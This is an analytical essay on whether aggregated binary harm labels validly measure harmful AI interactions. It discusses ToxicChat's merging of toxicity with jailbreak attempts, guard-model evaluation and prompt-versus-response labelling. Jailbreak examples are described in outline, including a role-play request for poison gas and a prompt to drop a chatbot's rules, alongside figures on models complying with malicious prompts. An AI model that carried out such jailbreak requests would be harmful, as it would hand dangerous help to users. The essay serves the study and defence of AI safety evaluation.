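# Whether aggregated binary labels can validly measure harmful AI interactions

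## What a harm label is and what it takes for one to be valid

A harm label records whether an annotator, who may be a person or a model, judged an exchange between a user and an AI system to be harmful. Many safety datasets give each exchange a single binary label, such as "toxic" or "not toxic". Developers use these labels to train and test systems, so claims about how often AI systems behave harmfully depend on how well the labels measure harm.

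In an invented exchange, a user politely asks a chatbot to play a retired chemistry teacher in a novel and to have the character explain how to make a poisonous gas from cleaning products. The chatbot declines to give the procedure and offers to write the scene without it. Is the exchange harmful, yes or no?

An annotator who looks at the wording will answer no, because it contains no insults. One who looks at what the user wants may well answer yes, because the message is a jailbreak attempt, a prompt written to get a model to produce what its rules forbid, even though it failed. The reply on its own is harmless. No dangerous information changed hands in the exchange as a whole, which suggests no, but a security team searching its logs for people who probe the system would want a yes. The user may also really be writing a novel. Careful, competent annotators can give any of these answers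 because the question leaves open what they should judge and by what standard.

### From exchange to dataset

The people who build a dataset either settle those matters or leave them to the annotators. They begin by choosing a sample. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, point out that this choice determines what the resulting numbers mean. A random sample of ordinary use can show how often a typical user encounters harmful text. A sample of deliberate attacks helps developers build defences, but it doesn't show how common harm is in daily use.

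The builders then write guidelines that say what counts as harmful, preferably with examples and counterexamples, and recruit annotators. Specialists notice things that others miss, members of a targeted group bring experience of the harm, and crowdworkers cost least but may need more training. Pilot rounds expose ambiguities in the guidelines. Several annotators usually label each exchange, and a rule, most often a majority vote, combines their labels into one. The builders often release a file with a single column of labels, which other researchers treat as "ground truth", the correct answers against which they score a system. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, object to this habit of treating measurements of something unobservable as if they were direct, error-free observations.

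Developers use the labels to train and test filters, the classifiers that screen prompts or replies. Researchers also use them to estimate how common harm is and to compare models, for instance by attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a judge (a person, classifier or language model) marks the model as having complied. A label that suits one use may not suit another. A "yes" on the role-play exchange helps someone training a filter for suspicious prompts but is an error for someone estimating how often the model gives out dangerous instructions. For this reason, Wallach and colleagues hold that people must re-examine a measurement's validity whenever they use it in a new context.

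### Four levels between a concept and a number

Wallach and colleagues keep such questions apart by adapting a four-level scheme from political science. Adcock and Collier (2001) devised the scheme in *Measurement Validity* with contested concepts such as democracy in mind.

- The background concept is everything people might mean by a word such as "harmful".
- The systematized concept is the explicit definition that a particular group of researchers adopts, including the observable signs of the thing and how those signs combine.
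- The measurement instruments are the procedures and artifacts that produce labels: guidelines, classifiers, scoring rules, aggregation procedures.
- The measurements are the labels or scores themselves.

Systematization leads from the first level to the second, operationalization from the second to the third, and application from the third to the fourth. Researchers also examine the results, a process called interrogation, and may revise any of their earlier choices in response.

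Wallach and colleagues use text that demeans social groups as an example. The background concept covers every possible group and every sense of "demeaning". Researchers narrow it by choosing particular groups and listing linguistic patterns that linguists and psychologists associate with demeaning speech, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. They then decide to count the occurrences of each pattern and add up the counts. These choices are still theoretical, and the researchers put them into practice in the next step, when they choose annotators, write guidelines and set up a procedure for adding the counts.

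A binary harm label needs a combining rule too, usually the "any" rule, which makes the label positive if at least one harm is present. Such a label is a composite label. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) use this rule themselves in an earlier workshop paper with the same title, where a classifier's binary labels record whether one or more of the patterns appear. The adding rule gives a reply with one animal comparison a score of 1 and a reply with ten a score of 10, but the "any" rule gives both the same label. The majority vote is a second combining rule, and it gives a three-to-two split the same label as a unanimous vote of five.

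Both rules are part of the instrument rather than the concept of harm, so researchers can test or replace either one without changing their view of what harm is. The systematized concept should already specify that harms are interchangeable for the purpose at hand, and the "any" rule should implement that decision. According to Wallach and colleagues, machine-learning researchers often skip systematizing the concept and go straight from a broad idea to an instrument. Crowdworkers for StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two well-known tests of stereotyping in language models, received only a high-level definition, so each had to decide individually whether, for example, a true generalization about a group is a stereotype. When builders of a harm dataset do the same, the annotators' judgments and the aggregation rule together produce an unwritten definition of harm.

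Adcock and Collier distinguish disputes over what a concept should mean from disputes over whether a measure captures it, and argue that researchers can settle the second kind only by holding a definition fixed. Two people who disagree about the role-play exchange may disagree only about what "harm" should mean.

### Kinds of validity

The concern that a test might not measure what it is named for comes from psychology. A committee of the American Psychological Association introduced the term "construct validity" in the early 1950s while working out what testers should investigate before publishing a test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic account of the idea. A construct is the abstract quality a test is meant to measure, such as anxiety or, here, harmfulness. If everyone accepts an existing measure of that quality, a tester only needs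 to correlate the test with it. Construct validity becomes the issue when no available measure fully defines the quality.

One of Cronbach and Meehl's examples applies almost unchanged to safety classifiers. A psychologist checks whether a drawing test detects "compulsive rigidity" by comparing it with a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist rated one easy-going patient as rigid partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Cronbach and Meehl regarded the test and the rating as partial samples of the same trait, and saw no reason to treat the rating as the truth. Likewise, when a classifier disagrees with the majority-vote labels researchers score it against, the label may be wrong. Cronbach and Meehl still saw a use for rough criteria. People first trusted thermometers because the readings broadly matched their sense of hot and cold, and later came to trust the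 readings over that sense. Crude harm labels might also be a starting point for better measures, provided that nobody treats them as final.

The vocabulary then grew out of hand. By 2001 Adcock and Collier could count 37 adjectives that scholars had attached to the word "validity", and they recommended treating the various kinds as different evidence for one thing. Jacobs and Wallach brought the tradition into computer science through the study of fairness. They distinguish seven aspects and insist that validity is always a matter of degree. Six of the seven matter most for harm labels. (The other, hypothesis validity, asks whether the measurements bear out what researchers already know about the construct, and it shades into predictive validity.)

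*Face validity* means that the measurements look plausible. If a reader samples fifty exchanges labeled "unsafe" and a dozen are requests for cake recipes, the label lacks face validity. Looking plausible is only weak evidence that a label is valid. Adcock and Collier avoid the term "face validity" because they found so many definitions of it.

*Content validity* concerns whether a measure covers the whole construct and nothing else. Adcock and Collier ask whether the measure omits key elements and whether it includes inappropriate ones. Their example of omission is a set of democracy measures whose makers defined democracy by universal suffrage but counted only whether men could vote. Guidelines that define harm broadly but list only insults and threats also omit key elements, since an annotator who follows them won't label instructions for self-harm as harmful. Guidelines that count every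 swear word as harm include inappropriate elements.

*Convergent validity* is agreement with other measures of the same construct that researchers have already validated. For instance, researchers might compare crowdworkers' labels for conversations about suicide with those of experienced clinicians. The other measures need to be validated first because two measures can agree by sharing a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. They note that it would probably correlate with other tools that also treat arrests as a stand-in for crimes, and that this correlation would only hide the problem. Two harm datasets can likewise agree because their similar guidelines have the same flaws.

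*Discriminant validity* is evidence that a measure does not track constructs it should be distinct from. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, made it a requirement alongside convergence. Their classic example of failure is a test of "social intelligence" whose parts correlated no better with one another than with parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness, so the data gave no evidence of a separate social ability. A harm label lacks discriminant validity if it tracks profanity so closely that friendly swearing gets a "yes" and a polite request for poison gas gets a "no". Some correlation with profanity is expected, because abusive messages often contain it.

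A measurement has *predictive validity* if it predicts related facts that were not used to make it. If a response label captures real danger, responses with a positive label should draw more complaints from users who never saw the label. Jacobs and Wallach cite a case in which American hospitals used patients' predicted costs to measure their need for extra care. Black and white patients with similar predicted costs differed in health, because Black patients had incurred different costs in the past than white patients with the same needs.

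*Consequential validity* concerns what happens when people use the measurements. Wallach and colleagues imagine a developer who uses labels for demeaning text to suppress it, which also blocks replies to members of the demeaned groups who want help writing about their own lives. An instrument can do well on every other kind of validity and still have this effect.

Wallach and colleagues argue that checking an instrument against labelled data, a common defence of current practice, is only one narrow kind of check. It is also circular when the labels themselves are in doubt.

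### Reliability and Cohen's kappa

Dataset builders most often report reliability, which is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result, whether or not it measures the right thing. Random error lowers reliability, while systematic error, which pushes results the same way every time, is a problem of validity. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, a 2025 paper on language models as judges, applies this distinction to AI evaluation. Adcock and Collier note that methodologists disagree about whether a very unreliable measure can still be valid "on average". Nobody in that dispute holds that reliability is enough to make a measure valid.

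Campbell and Fiske define reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by the most similar methods possible, and validity as agreement between attempts by the most different methods. They reanalysed a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated their classmates. The ratings of courtesy had a reliability of 0.82, but they correlated at 0.74 with the ratings of honesty and at only 0.13 with courtesy as measured by a word-association test. The ratings were consistent, but apparently because they reflected whom the children liked. Annotators who share a background and guidelines can be consistent in the same way, and Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, warn that two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong. Five people asked to mark every message that contains an obscenity will agree almost perfectly, but all five will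 pass the role-play prompt as harmless.

Agreement between annotators is still worth measuring, because its absence is a warning that some of them are wrong or that the scheme does not suit the data. The simplest figure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two annotators chose the same label. It flatters them when one label is rare, since two people who answer "harmless" nearly every time will agree nearly every time whatever they think of the difficult cases. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

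κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

Here Aₒ is the observed agreement and Aₑ is the agreement that two annotators would reach if each kept their own overall proportions of "harmful" and "harmless" but assigned the labels independently. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose that annotators A and B label 1,000 exchanges and each finds 40 harmful:

| | B: harmful | B: harmless | Total |
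|---|---|---|---|
| A: harmful | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| A: harmless | 25 | 935 | 960 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The two annotators agree on 950 of the 1,000 exchanges, so Aₒ is 0.95. Chance alone would give 0.04 × 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.9232. Kappa is therefore 0.0268 / 0.0768, or about 0.35. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* (Bland, 2015) reproduces scales that class this value as "fair". Kappa is the less misleading figure because, as the table shows, both annotators found harm in only 15 of the 65 exchanges where at least one did.

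Kappa depends on how common the rarer label is. In a simple model from Bland, two annotators who are each right 95% of the time reach a kappa of 0.81 if half the exchanges are harmful, but only 0.25 if 2% are. The same annotators would look excellent on a dataset with many attacks and poor on ordinary traffic, so kappas from datasets with very different shares of harm are not comparable.

Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, prefer Gwet's AC1 to kappa because kappa can be low despite high agreement when one category is rare. Three evaluators in their study classified 57 clinical trials by whether the researchers had randomized individuals or whole communities. Raw agreement was 84%, kappa 0.04 and AC1 0.88. But one evaluator found no community trials while the other two found four and six, so the low kappa reflected some real disagreement. Harm is usually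 the rare category and the one that people care about, so a statistic that can stay high despite disagreement about the rare category is an awkward choice. Publishing the full table of counts beside any coefficient would let readers see how the evaluators disagreed.

### Three kinds of aggregation

Such a table requires each annotator's labels, which a dataset with one final label per exchange no longer contains. Combining annotators' labels into one is one of three kinds of aggregation that a binary harm label can involve.

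Aggregating over harms combines several kinds of harm into one composite label. For example, the toxicity label in ToxicChat, a dataset of real messages to a chatbot, covers both offensive content and jailbreak attempts. Aggregating over parts of the exchange combines a prompt label, for the user's message alone, and a response label, for the model's reply, into one conversation label. Aggregating over annotators replaces several people's labels with one, usually by majority vote.

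The three can interact in ways that are easy to miss. Suppose five annotators see the role-play exchange. Two mark it unsafe because the user wanted a recipe for poison, one marks it unsafe because even the harmless version of the scene seems to glamorize poisoning, and two mark it safe. The majority vote is "unsafe", but no majority agrees on what was wrong or even on which part of the exchange was at fault.

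Aggregation can still be reasonable. A filter must either block a message or let it through, and Adcock and Collier grant that a measure that captures the full content of a concept may be too cumbersome to use. Whether aggregation is appropriate depends on whether the user of the label needs the information that the rule discards.

The most sustained criticism of aggregating labels across annotators comes from perspectivism, the view in natural language processing that annotators' differing judgments can be information. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2021) contrasts this view with the "reductionist" practice of collapsing several ratings into one. Perspectivists therefore publish each annotator's labels and, according to *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025),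 evaluate systems against those individual labels instead of a single aggregated answer.

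## One label for offensive content and jailbreak attempts

Dataset builders decide which harms to combine when they write the annotation guidelines, before anyone labels an exchange. Offensive content and jailbreak attempts are a good test case because both appear in ordinary chatbot logs, several datasets and filters give them a single label, and researchers have published enough figures to check how well the two fit together.

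### The "any" rule with two harms

Let O be 1 when a prompt contains offensive content and J be 1 when it is a jailbreak attempt, with 0 otherwise. Under the "any" rule, the composite label H is the logical OR of the two:

H = O + J − O × J

| | Not a jailbreak attempt | Jailbreak attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Not offensive | A request for a cake recipe: negative | The polite role-play about poisonous gas: positive |
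| Offensive | An insult about someone's religion: positive | A jailbreak attempt full of slurs: positive |

A negative label means that a prompt is neither offensive nor a jailbreak attempt. A positive label means that it is offensive, a jailbreak attempt, or both, so an insult and a role-play jailbreak get the same label even though they are otherwise unrelated. If one chatbot receives 70 insults in 1,000 prompts and another receives 70 jailbreak attempts in 1,000, both operators would report a harm rate of 7%.

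Some builders publish a second column that marks jailbreak attempts, so readers can pick out the offensive prompts that aren't jailbreak attempts (H = 1 and J = 0). On the right-hand side of the table, readers still can't tell polite jailbreak attempts from abusive ones, because both have H = 1. Filling all four cells takes separate columns for O and J. Readers can compute the composite label from those two columns, but not the other way around.

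### Wording and purpose

As the role-play prompt showed, a prompt's wording and its purpose can call for different labels. A user who swears at a chatbot for ruining a recipe isn't attempting a jailbreak, and users who are attempting one have good reason to sound pleasant.

Offensive content and jailbreak attempts can also harm different people. Offensive text hurts those who read it or belong to the group it demeans, though perhaps nobody reads an insult typed to a chatbot. The possible victims of a jailbreak attempt are mostly outsiders, such as people who would breathe a toxic gas the user wanted help making. An operator might ignore the insult or have the chatbot answer calmly, but its engineers would want to save the jailbreak prompt, retrain the model against it and perhaps monitor the account. False alarms also affect different people. An overly strict offensiveness filter silences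 people who quote abuse they have received, while an overly strict jailbreak filter obstructs novelists and security researchers.

A prompt's form can be a poor guide to its purpose, as in two examples from the dataset described in *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026). One user sets up an elaborate role-play in a dystopian future and then asks for tips on aiming in a video game. Another asks, in one plain sentence, for an insult to use on someone with a hairy back. The annotators marked the role-play "completely safe" and the plain question "completely harmful".

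Automatic detectors can also confuse form and purpose. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) describes a way to detect jailbreaks from changes in a language model's uncertainty as it processes a prompt. The researchers measured success with AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random safe one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Against ordinary safe prompts, the method reached 0.94 on two of the three models tested. The figure fell to 0.35 when the researchers instead used harmless prompts that other people had written to resemble harmful ones. They concluded that the signal follows a prompt's structure rather than its harmfulness. A jailbreak detector can therefore lack discriminant validity because it reacts to harmless prompts that look like attacks.

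### How ToxicChat came to combine them

The best-documented case of merging the two is *ToxicChat*, a dataset that Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) built to show that filters trained on social media posts work badly on conversations with chatbots. They randomly sampled what people had typed into the public demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, between March 30 and April 12, 2023. They kept only English text and only the first message of each conversation, which left 10,166 prompts.

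Four of the researchers served as annotators. They started from a definition of undesired content that other researchers had written in 2019 to classify offensive social media posts. In a trial round, all four labeled the same 720 prompts, and a prompt counted as toxic if at least three of them labeled it toxic. During this round, they noticed prompts that seemed harmless but were meant to trick the chatbot into producing toxic content. They called these "a special case of toxic inputs", counted them as toxic and gave them an extra "jailbreaking" label.

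A sensible argument for using one label is that a user who tries to make a chatbot produce racist jokes has an offensive aim, even when the wording is inoffensive. The definition of toxicity already had to cover politely worded prompts, because one of the researchers' examples of a toxic prompt is a courteous request, with thanks, for a ranking of races by IQ. But the argument doesn't cover every prompt they had in mind. In one of their published jailbreak examples, the user asks for nothing offensive and only tries to get the chatbot to drop its rules for later requests.

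In the trial, the annotators agreed 96.11% of the time and found 7.22% of the prompts toxic. If 96.11% is an average over pairs of annotators, and each annotator marked about 7.22% of prompts toxic, the agreement expected by chance is 0.0722² + 0.9278², or 0.866. Cohen's kappa is then (0.9611 − 0.866) / (1 − 0.866), about 0.71. But 96.11% may instead be the share of prompts on which all four annotators agreed, since it corresponds to 692 of the 720 prompts. Pairs would then agree more often, and kappa would be between 0.81 and 0.85.

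Either value is respectable for a rare category. But both are for toxicity as a whole and give little information about jailbreak attempts. At the rate the researchers later found, the trial would have contained about 13 jailbreak attempts, and disagreement over all of them would have lowered overall agreement by less than two percentage points. Agreement also measures only reliability, so it can't show that jailbreak attempts belong under "toxicity".

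To save labor in the main round, the researchers screened prompts with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity-scoring tool trained on comments from sites such as Wikipedia. They treated 4,668 of the first 7,599 prompts as non-toxic without reading them because they scored below about 0.04. Two annotators labeled each remaining prompt, and the group discussed every disagreement. The researchers also used GPT-4 to look for toxic prompts that the annotators had missed.

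In the trial data, the Perspective cutoff would have missed only one toxic prompt in 48. That is reassuring for toxicity in general, but less so for jailbreak attempts, because the trial had so few. A tool trained on rude comments is most likely to miss jailbreak attempts that contain no rude words, so the published number of attempts may be somewhat low.

In the final data, 7.10% of prompts were labeled toxic and 1.75% jailbreaking, or about 722 and 178 prompts. The researchers' description implies that every jailbreak attempt also has the toxic label. If so, jailbreak attempts make up about a quarter of the positive class. The released file may contain exceptions. Promptfoo's *ToxicChat Plugin*, the documentation for a chatbot testing tool, describes the tool as selecting prompts with either label. Checking for the toxic label alone would be enough if every jailbreak attempt had it.

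The labels have also changed since the paper came out. In *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, Galinkin and Sablotny (2024) report 226 jailbreak attempts in the public version, although it has two fewer prompts than the original. After their own review of the prompts, they put the true number slightly lower. At least two releases are in use. The jailbreak detection paper *GradSafe* (2024) tested on ToxicChat-1123, while the *ToxicChat-T5-Large Model Card* from LMSYS, which hosts the dataset, gives results for release 0124. Two papers that report scores "on ToxicChat" may therefore have used different labels.

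### Detectors that find one and miss the other

Lin and colleagues then tested a range of detectors, and their results provide a rough test of discriminant validity. If jailbreak attempts were just another form of toxicity, detectors that are good at finding other toxic prompts should also be good at finding jailbreak attempts.

The researchers trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model, separately on individual older datasets, on six of those datasets combined, and on ToxicChat's training half. For each classifier, they reported precision (the share of prompts it flagged that were toxic), recall (the share of toxic prompts it flagged), and the share of jailbreak attempts it flagged as toxic.

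The paper does not report recall on the remaining toxic prompts, but we can estimate it because overall recall is a weighted average of recall on jailbreak attempts and recall on the other toxic prompts. The estimate assumes that all jailbreak attempts count as toxic and that they make up a quarter of the toxic prompts in the test data, as they do in the whole dataset. For the classifier trained on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written hate speech, recall on the other toxic prompts is then (61.3 − 0.25 × 80.0) / 0.75, or about 55%.

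| Training data | Precision (%) | Recall, all toxic prompts (%) | Recall, jailbreak attempts (%) | Implied recall, other toxic prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 20.4 | 61.3 | 80.0 | about 55 |
| RealToxicityPrompts (web text) | 36.9 | 67.5 | 37.7 | about 77 |
| Six older datasets combined | 50.2 | 37.2 | 5.1 | about 48 |
| ToxicChat | 75.9 | 68.7 | 83.5 | about 64 |

The ToxiGen classifier detected four in five jailbreak attempts and little more than half of the other toxic prompts. The combined classifier, whose training data included ToxiGen, detected nearly as many of the other toxic prompts but only one in twenty jailbreak attempts. Lin and colleagues concluded that a good toxicity detector might not be a good jailbreak detector.

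The ToxiGen result needs some discounting because four in five of the prompts that classifier flagged were false positives. A detector that flags everything would catch every jailbreak attempt. But the classifier's precision implies that it flagged between a fifth and a little over a third of harmless prompts, compared with 80% of jailbreak attempts, so indiscriminate flagging explains only part of the result. The test set was also small. The percentages that the researchers report for four ready-made detectors all fit a total of 86 jailbreak attempts, so a single prompt changes the result by more than a percentage point. Even so, the gap between 80% and 5% amounts to more than 60 prompts.

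Classifiers' performance on jailbreak attempts is very different from their average performance on other toxic prompts. Their performance might also vary among those other prompts. For example, a classifier that finds racist requests might miss obscene stories. ToxicChat has no labels for such subtypes, so the results can't show whether the rest of the toxic class is a single construct.

The ready-made detectors add little evidence because most of them did poorly on both toxic prompts and jailbreak attempts. OpenAI's moderation tool found 11.7% of toxic prompts and 10.5% of jailbreak attempts. Perspective, at its recommended threshold, found 2.7% and 1.2% (the latter apparently one prompt out of 86). HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities, found 60.5% of jailbreak attempts, but its precision of 6.3% was below the share of toxic prompts in the dataset, so flagging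 prompts at random would have worked at least as well.

The last row of the table supports merging the two categories under one label. The classifier trained on ToxicChat's composite label had the highest recall on jailbreak attempts of any detector tested, and reasonable recall on the rest. A classifier can apparently learn to detect two different kinds of content from one label, provided the training data contains enough of both.

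More recent results on the benchmark also seem to show a split, but they need careful reading. *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) scored 11 safety filters, often called guard models, separately on ToxicChat's two labels. It used macro F1, which balances precision and recall for each class and then averages the two classes. All 11 did worse on jailbreaking than on toxicity. WildGuard, for example, scored 0.81 on toxicity and 0.57 on jailbreaking.

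Part of the gap comes from the scoring. Several of the guards give a single safe-or-unsafe verdict, and Stepanov and Smechov appear to have compared that verdict with both columns. If so, a guard that correctly flags an insult is marked right in the toxicity column and wrong in the jailbreak column. Even a detector that reproduced the 2023 toxicity labels perfectly would score only about 0.68 against the jailbreak labels. The low scores therefore don't prove that the guards miss jailbreak attempts, but they do show that an "unsafe" verdict from such a guard can't be taken to mean "jailbreak attempt". A separate jailbreak output doesn't guarantee a high score either, since the largest Opir model has one and scored 0.66.

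### When disguise misleads the labelers

So far the labels have been the standard for judging detectors, but a disguise that fools a detector may also fool whoever assigned the label. Ferrao and colleagues offer some evidence of this from WildGuardMix, a large training set for guard models. Unlike ToxicChat, WildGuardMix records separately whether a prompt is harmful and whether it is adversarial, meaning written to get past safeguards. An adversarial prompt can therefore be labeled "safe".

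To find difficult cases, the researchers trained three classifiers on part of the data and kept prompts from the rest that the classifiers rated, on average, 35% to 65% likely to be harmful. Six university students labeled the selection without seeing the original labels. For each prompt, they wrote one sentence about what the user wanted and then rated harm on a four-point scale, which the researchers later reduced to safe or harmful. After unusable prompts were removed, 1,275 remained, of which 70.1% were adversarial.

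The new labels matched the old ones for 72.5% of the prompts. Another 15.2% were labeled safe in the dataset but judged harmful by the students, and the remaining 12.3% were the reverse. The change from safe to harmful was more common among adversarial prompts (18.7%) than among the others (7.0%).

Ferrao and colleagues describe those last two figures as shares of the prompts originally labeled "safe", but they must be shares of all adversarial and all non-adversarial prompts. Weighting them by the two groups' shares of the sample gives 0.701 × 18.7 + 0.299 × 7.0 = 15.2, which is exactly the overall percentage of prompts that moved from safe to harmful. The rate of change among adversarial prompts originally labeled "safe" is therefore higher than 18.7%. The contrast between the groups is also less clear than it looks, because adversarial prompts may have started with a larger share of "safe"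 labels to overturn.

The students also disagreed with one another, with a kappa of 0.55 on the 225 prompts that more than one of them labeled. If they found about half of those prompts harmful, their raw agreement was roughly 78%, only a little higher than their agreement with the original labels. Many of the changed labels are probably on prompts about which reasonable people differ. There is some evidence that the new labels are better. A classifier trained on them reached an average F1 of 0.811 on other benchmarks, compared with 0.800 for one trained on the old labels for the same prompts. The sample was chosen to be difficult, so the 27.5% rate of disagreement with the original labels should not be applied to WildGuardMix as a whole.

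The researchers' study of their classifier's mistakes reveals more about the merged label. On WildGuardMix's test set, 69% of the mistakes were harmful prompts that the classifier labeled safe, often because the user's cover story made them look legitimate. On ToxicChat the mistakes were more evenly split, and many were false alarms on innocent prompts that contained words associated with harm. A developer who can only make the single verdict stricter or more lenient will reduce one kind of mistake but increase the other.

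### Merging as a declared index

The best defense of the composite label is that the differences between its parts don't matter. This defense relies on the distinction in measurement theory between reflective and formative measures.

In a reflective measure, the construct causes the things that researchers observe. Anxiety, for example, causes sleeplessness, worry and a racing heart. If η is the level of anxiety, each observed symptom xᵢ is

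xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ

where λᵢ is how strongly anxiety affects that symptom and εᵢ is everything else that affects it. Because the symptoms share a cause, they should rise and fall together. Researchers can drop one of several good questions from an anxiety questionnaire and still measure the same thing.

In a formative measure, the parts make up the construct. An index of socioeconomic status might combine income, education and occupation:

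S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

A pay rise increases someone's status on this index even if their schooling stays the same. The parts of such an index need not be correlated, although weak correlation would be a serious problem for an anxiety questionnaire. Leaving out a part changes what the index means, and its makers have to justify the weights they choose.

Lin and colleagues' detector results count against treating ToxicChat's toxicity label as reflective. They do not suggest a single underlying quality that shows up sometimes as an insult and sometimes as a jailbreak attempt. The label is defensible as a formative index. It could stand for "prompts that this service will not pass to the model", which would cover both kinds because the operator has decided to stop both.

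Merging the two labels is most clearly justified for a blocking filter, which stops a prompt if either harm is present and gives the user the same refusal. Merging also provides more examples for training a classifier, since 178 jailbreak attempts are few. A filter can still record the separate categories. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard model whose policy lists nine categories, including "jailbreak", which applies only to prompts, and "unethical acts", which includes insults and offensive language. The model gives both an overall verdict and the category, so an operator can act on the verdict while an analyst counts the categories.

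The defense holds only if the makers declare the label to be an index and a single action follows from it. A column called "toxicity" doesn't meet the first condition, because most readers will take it to mean offensive content. Someone who quotes ToxicChat's 7.10% as the rate of offensive prompts is including jailbreak attempts, without which the rate would be about 5.35%.

The second condition fails when different people have to respond differently to a positive label. A security team that wants new attacks to study would have to find them among three times as many other prompts. Combining the labels also causes problems in evaluation. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes an audit that traced some disputed ToxicChat verdicts to combining two labels into one, especially where the chatbot had refused a jailbreak attempt.

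An index also needs deliberately chosen weights, but under the "any" rule the weights depend on how common each kind of positive is in the traffic. Recall on ToxicChat gives jailbreak attempts a weight of one quarter only because they made up a quarter of the toxic prompts on the Vicuna demo in early 2023. On that mix, the classifier trained on RealToxicityPrompts has higher recall than the one trained on ToxiGen, but the ToxiGen classifier would have higher recall on a service where jailbreak attempts made up more than about a third of the positives.

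Finally, a high overall score doesn't show that a detector catches every kind of content the label covers. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) presents a guard model called ARBITER and treats its strong scores on three benchmarks, including ToxicChat, as evidence that it detects jailbreak attempts, since all three contain some. That inference is weak for ToxicChat. With the 2023 labels, a detector that missed every jailbreak attempt but was otherwise perfect would have a precision of 100%, a recall of about 75% and an F1 of 0.86, well above the 0.72 of the classifier that Lin and colleagues trained on the dataset itself. ARBITER's developers also tested it on WildJailbreak, a dataset made specifically for studying jailbreaks, where it detected 96.15% of the attempts.

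## Labelling the prompt, the response or the whole conversation

Even a dataset with separate columns for offensive content and jailbreak attempts may not specify which part of the exchange each column describes. A "harmful interaction" may be one in which the user asked for something harmful, the model wrote something harmful, or the exchange led to harm. When builders publish one label per exchange, readers often have to guess which meaning the builders intended.

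### One prompt, two models

Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, give the example of a user who asks how to get into a neighbor's Wi-Fi without the password. Model A refuses and starts to offer help in case the user is locked out of their own network. Model B starts listing the steps. Let x be the prompt and m the model that answers it:

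P(x) = 1 if x asks for something harmful, and 0 otherwise

R(x, m) = 1 if m's reply to x is harmful, and 0 otherwise

P is the prompt label and R is the response label, which Mishra and colleagues call an interaction label. The Wi-Fi question has P(x) = 1 whichever model receives it, but R(x, A) = 0 and R(x, B) = 1. An annotator can assign P before any model has answered, but can assign R only after a particular model has replied, so a new version of that model needs new R labels.

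The label for a response still depends on the prompt. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), researchers judged each reply from the companion chatbot Replika in the context of the message just before it, reasoning that a response that supports someone with a minor worry may harm someone in acute danger.

Builders can apply the "any" rule to the prompt and response labels to get a conversation label, or they can ask annotators to judge the transcript as a whole. Under the "any" rule, both Wi-Fi exchanges are positive, even though Model A refused.

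### How far the two labels diverge

Mishra and colleagues measured the gap by collecting about 6,000 prompts from four public sources and having seven open-weight models answer every one. The models came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and had between 2 and 27 billion parameters. Each prompt kept the label from its source. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, then judged whether each reply complied with a malicious intent. The researchers dropped 56 replies on which the judge gave no clear answer, which left 41,944 prompt-response pairs.

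The sources had labeled 53% of the prompts malicious, but the judge found only 3.66% of the prompt-response pairs harmful. Prompt labels and response labels matched on 50.46% of pairs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.06.

Those figures look like pure chance, but the published totals allow a closer look. Suppose that h harmful replies followed malicious prompts. The labels then match on those h pairs and on every safe reply to a benign prompt. Solving for h gives about 1,490 and fixes the rest of the table to within about 30 pairs:

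| | Harmful reply | Safe reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious prompt | about 1,490 | about 20,730 | about 22,220 |
| Benign prompt | about 50 | about 19,680 | about 19,730 |

About 97% of the harmful replies followed prompts labeled malicious. If all of them had, agreement would have risen only to 50.7% and kappa to 0.065, because malicious prompts were much more common than harmful replies. Agreement was therefore close to the highest possible given how common each label was. Marking all 6,000 prompts harmless would have matched the response labels on 96.34% of pairs.

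The prompt label in this corpus is best understood as a warning that a harmful reply is more likely. Replies to malicious prompts were harmful 6.7% of the time and replies to benign prompts about 0.25% of the time, a more than twentyfold difference. However, using the prompt label to estimate how often these models gave harmful replies would overstate the rate by a factor of more than fourteen.

The result also depends on the judge. Two people labeled a sample of 1,050 pairs, 150 from each model, and agreed on 92.57% of them (kappa 0.66). The first person marked 161 pairs as harmful and the second marked 103. These figures imply that both saw harm in 93 of the 171 pairs that at least one of them marked. The judge marked 163, close to the first person's total. If the second person's labels lowered the count by the same proportion across the whole corpus, the rate of harmful replies would be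 about 2.3% instead of 3.66%.

Prompt labels matched one person's labels on 61% of the sample and the other's on 57%, so the gap isn't specific to Gemini. But the judge found harm in 15.5% of these pairs, about four times the rate in the corpus, so the sample evidently wasn't typical and its agreement figures may not hold for the rest.

### How much the choice of prompts explains

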